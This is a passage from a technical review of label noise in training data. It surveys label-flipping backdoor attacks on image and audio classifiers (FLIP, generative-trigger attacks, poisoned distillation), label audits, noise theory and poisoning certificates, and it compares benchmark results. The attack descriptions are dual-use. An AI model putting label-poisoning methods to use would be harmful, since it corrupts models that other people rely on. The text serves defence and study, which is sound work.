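|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Accuracy can hide such a failure because it is an average in which each class counts in proportion to its size. If class c makes up a share β_c of the test set and the model gets a share a_c of it right, then

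overall accuracy = Σ_c β_c a_c.

Suppose that wrong labels lower the accuracy on class k from a_k to a′_k and change nothing else. The loss of overall accuracy is then

β_k (a_k − a′_k) ≤ β_k,

because a class's accuracy cannot fall by more than 1. A class that makes up 3% of the data can therefore cost at most 3 points, even if the model gets every member of it wrong.

Dahme presents this bound as holding for any model and any attack, but it depends on two conditions. First, the share has to be the class's share of the test set, which equals its share of the training set only if both sets have the same mix of classes. Second, the other classes have to keep their accuracy. Buses probably sound more like trucks than cars do, and if the model starts classifying them as cars too, their share has to be added to the bound. The bound is also loose for balanced data. In CIFAR-10 each class is a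 tenth of the test set, so misclassifying all of one class would lower accuracy by up to ten points.

Someone who had also trained on the correct labels could well notice an accuracy drop of about 2.9 points. Dahme argues that the drop would disappear in the variation between training runs, but on a fixed test set of, say, 1,440 recordings, the chance error of an 87.6% score is only about 0.9 points. The attack is hard to detect mainly because the user has only the poisoned model and nothing to compare it with.

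### Does the study explain so large an effect?

The 0.5% rate is a share of all labels. Only about 182 of the training recordings are trucks, so 48 flips relabel 26% of them as cars. That is well below the 50% limit for pair flipping, and it leaves 134 trucks labelled "truck", almost three times as many as are labelled "car".

Dahme argues that too few correctly labelled trucks remain for the model to learn a coherent concept of a truck, and acknowledges that the small size of the class is part of the reason. If a recording is a truck with probability p and a car otherwise, then after the flips "truck" is its more likely label only if 0.74p > 0.5, so p has to exceed 68% instead of 50%. The model would therefore classify ambiguous trucks as cars. But the clean model classified almost no trucks as cars, so this effect could make the model classify 96% of them as cars only if nearly every truck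 had a p between 50% and 68%.

Other figures in the table are also odd. Flipping 96 labels relabels more than half of the trucks, which should do far more harm than flipping a quarter of them, but the result is the same. The last row cannot be right as described, because there are fewer than 192 trucks to flip. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, losing 96% of them should have lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points, but accuracy did not change. Either the clean model already misclassified most trucks in some other way, or accuracy on another class rose enough to compensate. That rise could happen if the clean model had mistaken some cars for trucks and the poisoned one stopped doing so.

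The paper doesn't report the clean model's accuracy on each class, which would settle the matter. A model that always answered "car" would score 84.4% on this data, only three points below the real model's 87.6%, so overall accuracy is very weak evidence of how well the model classifies trucks. The arithmetic of the bound is correct either way. The 95.7% figure comes from one small network and probably about 39 test trucks, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

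Dahme also added a trigger, a bright square in the corner of the spectrogram (the picture of the sound that the network receives). The network classified trucks as cars at the same rate, 94.9%, with and without the square, so the flipped labels alone caused the errors. The attack was therefore targeted rather than a true backdoor, which works only when the trigger is present.

### A backdoor made of labels alone

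A successful backdoor is harder to find because an ordinary test set contains no inputs with the attacker's trigger. The class-share bound applies to any group of inputs, and the share of triggered inputs is zero, so errors on them don't lower test accuracy. Test accuracy can change only if the wrong labels also affect predictions on inputs without the trigger.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels. Their attack, FLIP, makes a small share of the labels wrong and leaves every image unchanged. Earlier backdoor attacks usually added a trigger to some training images and gave them the attacker's chosen label, so that the network learned to connect the two, and images without the trigger were therefore thought to be safe.

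A network can learn to react to a pattern that appears nowhere in its training data, because the data affect the network only through the updates they cause to its weights, and quite different data can cause similar updates. FLIP looks for wrong labels on ordinary images that together push the network in nearly the same direction as images with the trigger would have, though no single flip plants the backdoor. Flipping the labels of the images most similar to the trigger worked hardly better than flipping labels at random, so resemblance to the trigger does not explain the effect.

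The comparison with random choice is the most useful result for the study of label noise. Both halves of the next table use CIFAR-10, and the trigger is a faint wave pattern meant to make the model classify trucks as deer. The random version relabels randomly chosen trucks as deer. "Attack success" is the share of test trucks carrying the trigger that the model classifies as deer. Clean accuracy is 92.4% without any flips.

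| Labels flipped | FLIP: clean accuracy | FLIP: attack success | Random: clean accuracy | Random: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 91.7 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7 | 99.4 | 91.0 | 16.2 |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9 | 99.8 | 90.0 | 23.0 |
| 5,000 (10%) | not given | not given | 83.0 | 94.9 |

At 1,000 flips, the two training sets have the same noise rate and the two models have nearly the same accuracy, but only one model has a working backdoor. In the bottom row, every truck has the wrong label and accuracy falls by 9.4 points, just under the ten that the class-share bound allows.

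In the random column, relabelling 1,500 trucks, 30% of the class, sent 23% of trucks to the wrong class. Dahme flipped a slightly smaller share in the acoustic study and reports 96%. Both results could be correct, since CIFAR-10 has far more trucks and no dominant class, but the gap is another reason to want the missing per-class figures.

FLIP works less well in some settings. With a trigger that changes only three pixels, 1,000 flips gave a success rate of 21%. With the wave pattern and a much larger network (VGG-19), the rate was 48%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, it levelled off at about 57%. When the user retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network on CIFAR-10, 1,500 flips gave 40%. These figures mostly assume that the attacker has the training images. An attacker with a fifth of them got 22% from 1,500 flips.

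The same danger exists when a model produces the labels. In knowledge distillation, a user trains a small model, the student, on clean images with soft labels from a larger model, the teacher. Jha and colleagues adapted FLIP to choose soft labels that raised the student's attack success rate above 95%, while its clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal. Distillation had been considered a defence because attack success was only 0.2% in a student whose teacher had an ordinary backdoor.

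In FLIP the trigger is fixed beforehand. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the attacker choose the trigger too, using a generative model to find features that already occur in some natural images. This attack needs fewer wrong labels and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. They report success on six datasets and against most existing defences.

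### Auditing the labels

A label audit looks for examples whose labels seem wrong and deletes them before training. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, compared several audits on FLIP's labels for CIFAR-10, where 1,500 labels were flipped and the defender had no trusted data. They then retrained the network on the examples each audit kept, which few earlier comparisons had done.

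Some of the audits are also used for ordinary label noise. A loss filter applies small-loss selection to the trained network. A neighbour check counts how many of an image's 20 most similar images have a different label. A prototype check tests whether an image fits the average image of another class better than that of its labelled class. Confident Learning, a standard tool, finds label errors from predicted class probabilities. Three other audits, SPECTRE, activation clustering and spectral signatures, come from research on backdoors. They search each class for an unusual subgroup without checking whether a label fits its image.

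An audit compares images by numerical features, and the choice of features mattered more than the choice of check. On an attack that turns dogs into cats, the neighbour check's AUC for spotting flipped labels was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, barely better than guessing. Training on the wrong labels had changed that network's features so that those labels looked right. The AUC was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network pretrained on images without labels, and 0.995 with features from the same kind of network as the poisoned one but trained on correct labels.

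The next table shows how many of the 48,500 correctly labelled images each audit had to delete to catch 90% of the flips. The prototype check used DINOv2 features and the others relied on the poisoned network.

| Audit | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype check | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reached 90% |
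| Loss filter | 14,382 | 29,393 |

These counts require knowing which labels were flipped, so they allow a fair comparison of the audits but don't show what a defender could achieve in practice. The retrained networks are the better test. The prototype check deleted about 6% of the images, and SPECTRE deleted a fifth of each class.

| Attack | Audit | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
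| Truck to deer | none | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| Truck to deer | Prototype check | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog to cat | none | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog to cat | Prototype check | 91.9 | 24.3 |

On trucks and deer, the prototype check removed the backdoor and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. On dogs and cats, the attack still worked on about a quarter of the targeted dogs, whereas a network trained on correct labels would call 6% of them cats. Two other pairs of similar classes, car to truck and cat to dog, also ended near 24%. This is probably because some dogs look like cats. Dey and Islam counted 265 training dogs that could be labelled "cat" without most of their neighbours having a different label, but no trucks that could be labelled "deer" in the same way. Only one of the four attacks had a count of zero, so the pattern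 is only suggestive.

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. On the dogs and cats, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than the prototype check (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack's success rate was 67% after deleting the images Confident Learning ranked as most suspicious, and 26% after deleting the same number using the prototype check. AUC measures the ranking of all 50,000 images, but only the top few percent were deleted.

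An attacker who knows the audit can also choose flips that it will score as normal. Against such an attacker, the prototype check, previously the best performer, caught 1.4% of the flips on dogs and cats, while the cruder neighbour check caught 58.5%. But avoiding detection makes the attack much less effective. With these flips, and 5% of the data deleted, attack success was 14% to 24%.

All of this comes from one dataset, one network and one working trigger. DINOv2 is already very good at recognising the kinds of object in CIFAR-10, and its features may be much less helpful on other images, such as medical scans. The rest of the labels were correct, whereas people mislabelled about 17% of the images in CIFAR-10N. An audit that deletes 6% of the images there might remove mostly honest mistakes.

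### What to measure instead

The noise rate and overall accuracy are not enough to detect this kind of noise. FLIP's 2% noise rate is far below the range reported for real datasets, which starts at 8%, and 1,000 random flips give the same noise rate and accuracy without creating a backdoor.

Accuracy measured separately for each class reveals targeted flips, and a confusion matrix also shows where the errors go. Both need trustworthy test labels, because if the same annotator called trucks "car" in the test set, the model's mistakes would count as correct answers. They also need enough examples of the rare class. Dahme's claim that per-class scores are useless against backdoors is too strong for FLIP, because 1,297 of its 1,500 flips were on trucks in Dey and Islam's count. If trucks account for the whole three-point drop in clean accuracy, accuracy on trucks could have fallen by as much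 as 30 points. Xu and colleagues' attack would show up less clearly in per-class scores.

To detect a backdoor, the defender has to examine the training labels, and checking a random sample is not enough. In the acoustic data, the 48 flipped trucks sit among roughly 5,700 recordings labelled "car", so a reviewer who listened to 100 of them would have a 43% chance of hearing no truck at all. An audit narrows the review to suspicious recordings, and works best with features from a network that has never been trained on the labels being checked.

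Dahme recommends storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the labels, so that any later change to the file shows up. This would guard against an intruder who edits the labels after the annotators have finished, but not against an annotator who enters the wrong labels in the first place.

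## What can be guaranteed under each kind of noise?

A guarantee covers every dataset that meets its assumptions, whereas an experiment shows how a method performed on the noise generated for it. The assumptions must therefore specify what the noise can do. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computation learning requires, does this by stating which decisions about the noise are left to chance and which are made by an adversary, who represents the worst case. The table lists the main two-class models, roughly from the weakest adversary to the strongest.

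| Noise | Learning theory's name | Chance decides | The adversary decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | random classification noise | which labels flip | one rate for all labels, below ½ |
| Class-dependent | class-conditional noise | which labels flip | one rate for each class |
| Instance-dependent | Massart noise | which labels flip | one rate for each input, capped below ½ |
| Tampering with labels | malicious classification noise | which examples are open to tampering | the labels of those examples |
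| Adversarial labels | label poisoning | nothing | which labels change, within a budget |
| Tampering with whole examples | malicious noise | which examples are open to tampering | their inputs and labels |

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses the word "noise" only for models in which the examples to corrupt are selected by chance. The last two rows have no strict order, because a poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt but cannot change their inputs, while an adversary in malicious noise can change the inputs but cannot choose the examples. All six models assume that the true class is one of the allowed labels, so they exclude open-set noise, for which Feng and colleagues proved separate results.

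### One rate for every label

Suppose that every label flips with probability η, and that a classifier h is wrong on a share R(h) of inputs. Then h disagrees with the noisy labels on a share

η + (1 − 2η) R(h).

At η = 0.3, a classifier with a true error of 10% disagrees with 34% of the labels, and a perfect one disagrees with 30%. The noise shrinks the gap between them from ten points to four but cannot reverse it. The classifier with the fewest disagreements is therefore still the best one, if there are enough data to see the smaller gap. Angluin and Laird worked out in 1988 how many examples are enough when a learner chooses among H candidates, one of them perfect. In Diochnos's version, the learner ends up with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

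m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. With 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,100 examples without noise, 5,900 at 20% noise and 53,000 at 40%. The learner can use any upper limit on η below ½ in place of η itself. It can also estimate η, because the best candidate's disagreement rate approaches it.

Symmetric losses, such as mean absolute error, produce the same straight line with k classes. Let C be the constant total of the loss over all k labels. With probability 1 − η the recorded label is the true one. Otherwise it is one of the k − 1 others, whose losses add up to C minus the loss for the true label. Averaging the two cases gives

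noisy risk = Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − kη/(k − 1)) × clean risk,

where "risk" means the average loss. The slope is positive as long as η is below (k − 1)/k, which is also where the true label stops being the most common one. So the classifier that minimises the noisy risk also minimises the clean risk, as *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* proves. Counting errors is itself a symmetric loss, and for k = 2 the formula reduces to the one above.

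Even mild symmetric noise can leave a linear model trained on a common loss no better than guessing, according to a result cited by Patrini and colleagues. Finding the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can also be very slow. For rules of the form "features 1, 3 and 7 are all present", this problem is NP-hard on an arbitrary sample, although another algorithm learns such rules quickly under random flips by using statistics over the whole sample to discard features. Parity functions, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain unknown inputs is odd, are easy to learn from clean examples. With random flips, no fast algorithm is known and the problem is widely believed to be intractable. Several cryptographic schemes depend on that belief.

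### One rate for each class

Suppose annotators call 30% of dogs "cat" and 10% of cats "dog". An ambiguous photograph with a clean probability p of being a dog gets the label "dog" with probability

q = 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.

For p = 0.6 this gives q = 0.46, so the photograph is more likely a dog but its label is more likely "cat". A learner who knows both error rates can undo the damage:

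p = (q − 0.1)/0.6.

In this example, answering "dog" whenever q exceeds 0.4, instead of 0.5, is enough. In general the denominator is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If the rates add up to one, q is the same for every photograph and the labels carry no information. If the rates are 50% and 40%, the division multiplies any mistake in the estimate of q by ten.

The backward correction applies the same inversion to the loss. Here the corrected loss for a photograph labelled "dog" is 1.5 times the loss for "dog" minus 0.5 times the loss for "cat". For one labelled "cat", it is 1.17 times the loss for "cat" minus 0.17 times the loss for "dog". A true dog is labelled "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time, so on average the "cat" terms cancel, leaving exactly the loss for "dog". Natarajan and colleagues proved the two-class result in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues extended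 it to any number of classes, provided that the transition matrix T has an inverse. Some corrected losses can be negative, and a T that is barely invertible makes them erratic, so Patrini and colleagues suggest blending T with the identity matrix, which represents no noise, before inverting it. Their forward correction needs no inversion, but it guarantees only that the best possible model is the same as for clean labels. The losses of all other models may differ.

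Both guarantees need T, which can be recovered from noisy labels only with an extra assumption. The estimate by Patrini and colleagues assumes that the data include, for each class, at least one example that certainly belongs to it. In the case above, an example that is certainly a dog has q = 0.7 and one that is certainly a cat has q = 0.1, so the highest and lowest values of q give both error rates. If the clearest dog in the data had only p = 0.9, its q would be 0.64, and the estimated error rate for dogs would be 36% instead of 30%. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) also estimates T from noisy samples alone. It assumes that each label is more likely for its own class than for any other, so dogs, for example, get the label "dog" more often than cats or foxes do.

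Symmetric losses do without T, but the photograph with p = 0.6 shows their weakness. Mean absolute error favours the most likely recorded label, so a network trained on it would answer "cat". The straight line between noisy and clean risk depended on every wrong label being equally likely, and that no longer holds. To restore the guarantee, *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* adds three conditions:

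- The true label must be the most common one for every class.
- The loss for any single label must not exceed C/(k − 1).
- Some available classifier must have a clean risk of zero.

Mean absolute error satisfies the condition on the size of the loss. The clean risk cannot be zero if the data include photographs like the one in the example, and the paper calls the zero-risk condition restrictive.

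### One rate for each example

Suppose annotators would label a particular photograph "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time. It might show a clear dog that 30% of them get wrong, a clear cat that 70% get wrong, or an ambiguous animal that they label without error. Under class-dependent noise, other photographs would help distinguish these cases because they share the same noise matrix T. When every photograph has its own matrix T(x), other photographs don't help, however many there are.

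Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With ten classes, the noisy label probabilities of one image have nine free values, while its clean probabilities and T(x) together have 99. One solution is always that the labels contain no errors and the noisy probabilities equal the clean ones.

Methods that estimate T(x) therefore need assumptions from outside the data. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists a limit on the noise rate, Xia and colleagues' blend of part-specific matrices, and additional information about T(x) as examples, and argues that such assumptions are hard to verify. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar images have similar matrices. This can make an estimate more stable but can't identify T(x) alone,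 because the no-mistakes solution uses the same matrix everywhere and so also satisfies the assumption. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides each input into a part that influences the errors and a part that does not, and proves that a causal version of T(x) is identifiable if the learner can recover the first part, so the difficulty becomes finding the right division.

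### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

A classifier does not need T(x), only the most probable class. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, whose subtitle is "Ignorance Is Bliss", built a theory on this point. Let pⱼ and qⱼ be the clean and noisy probabilities of class j for an input x. Their relative signal strength is

M(x) = minⱼ (max q − qⱼ) / (max p − pⱼ),

with 0/0 counted as infinite. It compares the lead of the top class in the noisy labels with its lead in the clean ones, for whichever rival makes the ratio smallest. A certain dog that gets the labels "dog", "cat" and "fox" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a signal strength of 0.3. If the most likely recorded label is wrong, the signal strength is zero, as for the photograph with p = 0.6 and q = 0.46. Symmetric noise with two classes gives 1 − 2η for every input, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's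 formula.

Suppose that the signal strength exceeds κ on all but a share ε of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method trained only on n noisy examples can guarantee, for every problem of this kind, an excess error below about

ε(K − 1)/K + (1/κ)√(1/n),

where K is the number of classes and the second term omits a constant. They then proved that simply minimising the errors on the noisy labels, with no correction at all, achieves

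ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

apart from constants and logarithms. V measures the flexibility of the model, which must be able to represent the best classifier for the noisy labels. With ten classes the unavoidable parts of the two bounds are 0.9ε and ε, so ignoring the noise is close to the best that any method can promise. Halving κ means that the same bound requires four times as much data. For images with a certain class, 40% symmetric noise over ten classes gives a κ of 0.556 and 40% pair flipping gives 0.2, so pair flipping needs nearly eight times as many examples.

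Loss correction can still be useful. The lower bound applies to a learner who knows nothing about the noise beyond ε and κ, but a learner who knows T can classify the photograph with q = 0.46 correctly. Near-optimality refers to the worst case in a large family of problems.

Zhu and colleagues also determined when ε is zero, so that ignoring the noise is harmless given enough data. If each input's class is certain, the condition is that its true label remains its most likely label, whether or not the noise depends on the input. If inputs may be ambiguous, a guarantee for all datasets requires the wrong labels to be equally likely, though their total rate may vary between inputs. Varying rates can mislead a model that is too simple to fit every input, because they give heavily mislabelled inputs less weight. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* shows that in this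 case, with ten classes and noise rates of up to 60%, the clean risk under a symmetric loss is at most three times the lowest possible.

The theory's bound depends on V/n, and a large network trained from scratch is so flexible that it can memorise every error. This would explain why standard training has done poorly on noisy labels despite the theory. Zhu and colleagues therefore took features from DINOv2, the network pretrained on images without labels, and fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. They used ordinary logistic regression and chose its settings by cross-validation on the same labels. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-N, in percent, with that of two methods from the benchmark's leaderboard.

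| Human labels | Linear classifier, noise ignored | ProMix | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 98.69 | 97.65 | 95.01 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 95.71 | 96.34 | 92.56 |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.17 | 73.79 | 71.13 |

The linear classifier beat the other methods on every label set except "worst". Much of its lead must come from DINOv2, which was trained on far more images than CIFAR contains, so the table is not a fair comparison between ignoring the noise and correcting it. It does show that 40% human noise lowers accuracy only slightly when the errors cannot affect the features. Zhu and colleagues also estimated that the most likely recorded label is wrong for at most 4% of images in the "worst" set, which is consistent with the three-point drop from "aggregate" to "worst".

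### What a learner can compute

Massart noise is the two-class form of instance-dependent noise in which each input's flip rate is at most η, for some η below ½. The best classifier is then the same for noisy and clean labels, and the number of examples needed is well understood. The difficulty is computational, even for halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. For decades nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could reach even 49% error when each label was flipped with probability at most 1%. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, found a fast algorithm with error at most η + ε, for arbitrarily small ε > 0 and any distribution of inputs.

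That error counts disagreements with the noisy labels, and Diochnos notes that it differs from error on clean labels. If 1% of inputs have a flip rate of 40% and the rest have none, the perfect classifier disagrees with 0.4% of the labels, but the algorithm is guaranteed only to keep its error to about 40%. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) gives a fast algorithm that learns the true halfspace when the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell-shaped one. Without such an assumption, the prospects for better guarantees are poor. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) proves limits for statistical query algorithms, a broad group that uses approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples.

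Agnostic learning makes no assumption about where the labels come from. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best available candidate, and for a finite set of candidates the 2,100 examples from the noise-free calculation are enough. The guarantee applies to data labelled in the same way as the training set, so if annotators call most huskies "wolf", an agnostic learner that does the same has met its goal. The goal can also be slow to reach. Diochnos cites a proof that agnostic learning of simple "and" rules with halfspaces is NP-hard.

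These hardness results differ in what they assume. The NP-hardness results rule out efficient algorithms if P differs from NP, the limits on statistical queries need no unproved conjecture, and the difficulty of noisy parity is itself an assumption.

### An adversary who picks the labels

Suppose two candidate classifiers give the same label to every image except huskies, which make up 10% of the data. One correctly labels them dogs and the other labels them wolves. A learner must choose the first classifier to get the error below 10%, and how much noise it can tolerate depends on the adversary.

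In malicious classification noise, a random share η of the examples is open to tampering, and an adversary chooses their labels. At η = 0.4, the adversary can change the labels of about 40% of the huskies, so most huskies still carry the correct label. Sloan proved that the sample size for random flips is also enough here. The adversary can do only one thing that random flips don't, which is to leave some of these labels correct. Each label left correct removes one disagreement between the true classifier and the data, and at most one for any other classifier, so the true classifier's lead doesn't shrink. Diochnos remarks that "malicious" is a slightly paradoxical name, since this noise usually contains fewer errors than the random kind.

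A poisoner who chooses which examples to relabel needs far fewer flips. If a tenth of the examples are huskies, relabelling just over half of them as wolves changes just over 5% of all labels, and the classifier that calls every husky a wolf then disagrees with the fewest labels. Diochnos proves that, for functions that depend only on how many of their inputs are ones, changing slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces any learner that minimises disagreements to an error of at least ε. Extra examples don't help, because the poisoner can change the same fraction of them.

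In malicious noise the adversary can also replace the images. Suppose it controls a random 9.1% of the examples and replaces each with a husky labelled "wolf". Correctly labelled huskies make up 10% of the remaining 90.9%, which is also 9.1%, so the learner sees equal numbers of huskies under each label. If the correct label were "wolf", the adversary could produce exactly the same data by adding huskies labelled "dog". No algorithm can tell the two situations apart, however much data it has. Kearns and Li used this argument to prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ε against malicious noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. If the adversary can change only the labels of randomly chosen examples, any rate below ½ can be tolerated.

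### Certificates for chosen labels

Worst-case theorems show that a poisoner can do harm, but a user wants to know whether a particular prediction is safe. A certificate is a number of label flips that provably cannot change the model's answer for a given test input, whatever the attacker knows. The best-known way to get one is partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi adapted to label flips in 2021:

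1. Extract features from the training images without using their labels.
2. Sort the images without using their labels, and divide them into separate parts.
3. Train one model on the labels in each part.
4. Let the models vote on each test input.

Each label belongs to one part, so flipping it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose that 100 models give 70 votes to "dog", 20 to "cat" and 10 to other classes. At worst, each flip moves one vote from "dog" to "cat", which narrows the 50-vote gap by two. After 24 flips, "dog" still leads by at least 46 to 44. A 25th flip can produce a tie, so 24 flips cannot change the prediction, however ties are broken.

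This count is cautious because it assumes that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flips each model needs. If every model in the example needed three, the attacker would need 75 flips to force a tie, so the prediction would be safe against 74. In general the models need different numbers of flips, and finding the smallest successful attack is a knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

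Their calculation relies on a mathematical equivalence between infinitely wide neural networks and kernel methods. For an SVM with a small enough penalty on violations of the margin, every training example has the same weight whatever its label. The prediction for a test input t is then the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢ Q(t, xᵢ),

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and Q measures the similarity between t and training input xᵢ. Each label adds its own term to the sum, so the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels with the largest terms in favour of the current answer until the sign changes. Counting those flips gives the exact certificate.

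When the CIFAR-10 training data was divided into 10 parts, half of the correctly classified test images could withstand 219 label flips. With 1,000 parts, where the exact and cautious counts agree, half could withstand 173. On MNIST, the number fell from 356 flips with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. These networks were trained with a strongly regularised regression loss; with weak regularisation, more parts helped. A single SVM-type model trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's evaluation certified no image beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether dividing the data makes a model more robust at all.

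The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For ordinary networks they are approximate, and the error shrinks as the width grows. The CIFAR-10 model is in effect a linear classifier, because it has one hidden layer with no non-linear step, on top of features from a pretrained network. A budget of 219 flips is also small compared with the 1,000 that FLIP used to plant its backdoor in an ordinary network on the same dataset.

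### Wrong labels and small changes to the input

Label noise that barely affects accuracy can still make a classifier easier to fool. Adversarial risk is the chance that a test input lies within some distance r of a point that the classifier labels wrongly. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) studies two-class models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Such a model misclassifies every mislabelled training point, so all inputs within r of one are vulnerable.

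They compared uniform random flips with a poisoner who places the same share of mislabelled points wherever they do the most harm. The flips produce at least half of the poisoner's adversarial risk if the radius r is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. Each of the poisoner's points makes the inputs in a ball of radius r vulnerable. A random error anywhere in that ball makes all the same inputs vulnerable at radius 2r, and the extra data make it likely that most of the balls that matter contain such an error. So for this kind of harm, an attacker gains little over random flips by choosing the labels carefully, whereas ALFA and FLIP make large gains over them.

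The result needs a great deal of data. A related theorem guarantees an adversarial risk of at least a quarter once the training set is large enough, but Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that this takes at least 10⁷⁸⁴ images for MNIST at r = 0.2. Experiments find the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that no much smaller training set would guarantee it for arbitrary classifiers and data, so the explanation for the experiments must lie in how neural networks fit wrong labels.

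Some label errors reduce robustness more than others. On CIFAR-10, a network that had fitted the majority-vote human labels, 9% of which were wrong, was almost as robust as one trained on correct labels, while uniform flips at the same rate made it clearly more vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to people mislabelling mostly unusual images, which have few neighbours that a memorised error could make vulnerable. For accuracy, however, the CIFAR-N experiments found human errors more harmful than synthetic ones with the same rates of confusion between classes.

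## Do methods that work under one kind of noise work under the others?

Methods that work under one kind of noise often do not work under the others, and the best method under one kind can be the worst under another. In the BadLabel study, Zhang and colleagues ran 11 published methods on CIFAR-10 under four kinds of noise, using each method's official code and the same network. The instance-dependent noise comes from Chen and colleagues' generator, which mislabels the most ambiguous images, whereas BadLabel mislabels the clearest ones.

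The table gives the best test accuracy (%) at a nominal noise rate of 40% for some of these methods and for Robust DivideMix. SOP gives every training example extra parameters that can absorb a wrong label. ProMix, like DivideMix, picks out trusted examples and trains on the rest without their labels.

| Method | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Instance-dependent | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.9 | 85.2 | 78.9 | 58.8 |
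| Co-teaching | 84.8 | 63.1 | 73.4 | 56.8 |
| ELR | 91.3 | 89.4 | 82.1 | 62.6 |
| SOP | 95.6 | 93.6 | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| DivideMix | 95.1 | 94.2 | 85.8 | 58.4 |
| ProMix | 97.0 | 96.1 | 91.3 | 48.4 |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 86.7 |

ProMix ranks first in the first three columns and last in the fourth. The paper gives a best score for ten of the 11 published methods. All ten beat standard training under symmetric noise, but only three do under BadLabel.

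Asymmetric noise looks mild in this table partly because its effective rate is only 20%. Standard training scores 85.2% under it, the same as under 20% symmetric noise. Co-teaching still finishes 22 points below standard training under asymmetric noise, perhaps because it discards too many correct labels.

Robust DivideMix has the most even scores across the four columns, and Zhang and colleagues use its average to argue that it is the more general method. It averages 89.5%, compared with 83.4% for DivideMix. Without the BadLabel column, DivideMix leads by 91.7% to 90.5%. The case for Robust DivideMix therefore depends on how often a user expects noise like BadLabel.

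The paper also credits Robust DivideMix with the highest accuracy at every BadLabel rate, but its tables contradict this. At 20% BadLabel noise on CIFAR-10, ProMix scored 95.0% and Robust DivideMix 92.1%. On CIFAR-100 at the same rate, six methods beat Robust DivideMix, including the original DivideMix. At 40% on CIFAR-100, RoG ended training at 58.6%, while Robust DivideMix peaked at 46.6%. Robust DivideMix is clearly ahead from 40% noise on CIFAR-10 and from 60% on CIFAR-100.

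### Selection makes a pattern stronger, right or wrong

The next table shows results for some of the same methods on CIFAR-10 as the BadLabel rate rises. The first row gives the share of training labels that are still correct.

| Best accuracy | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Standard training | 76.8 | 58.8 | 39.6 | 17.8 |
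| SOP | 85.0 | 66.3 | 42.6 | 12.7 |
| DivideMix | 84.8 | 58.4 | 28.4 | 6.9 |
| ProMix | 95.0 | 48.4 | 24.9 | 9.5 |
| Robust DivideMix | 92.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 27.4 |

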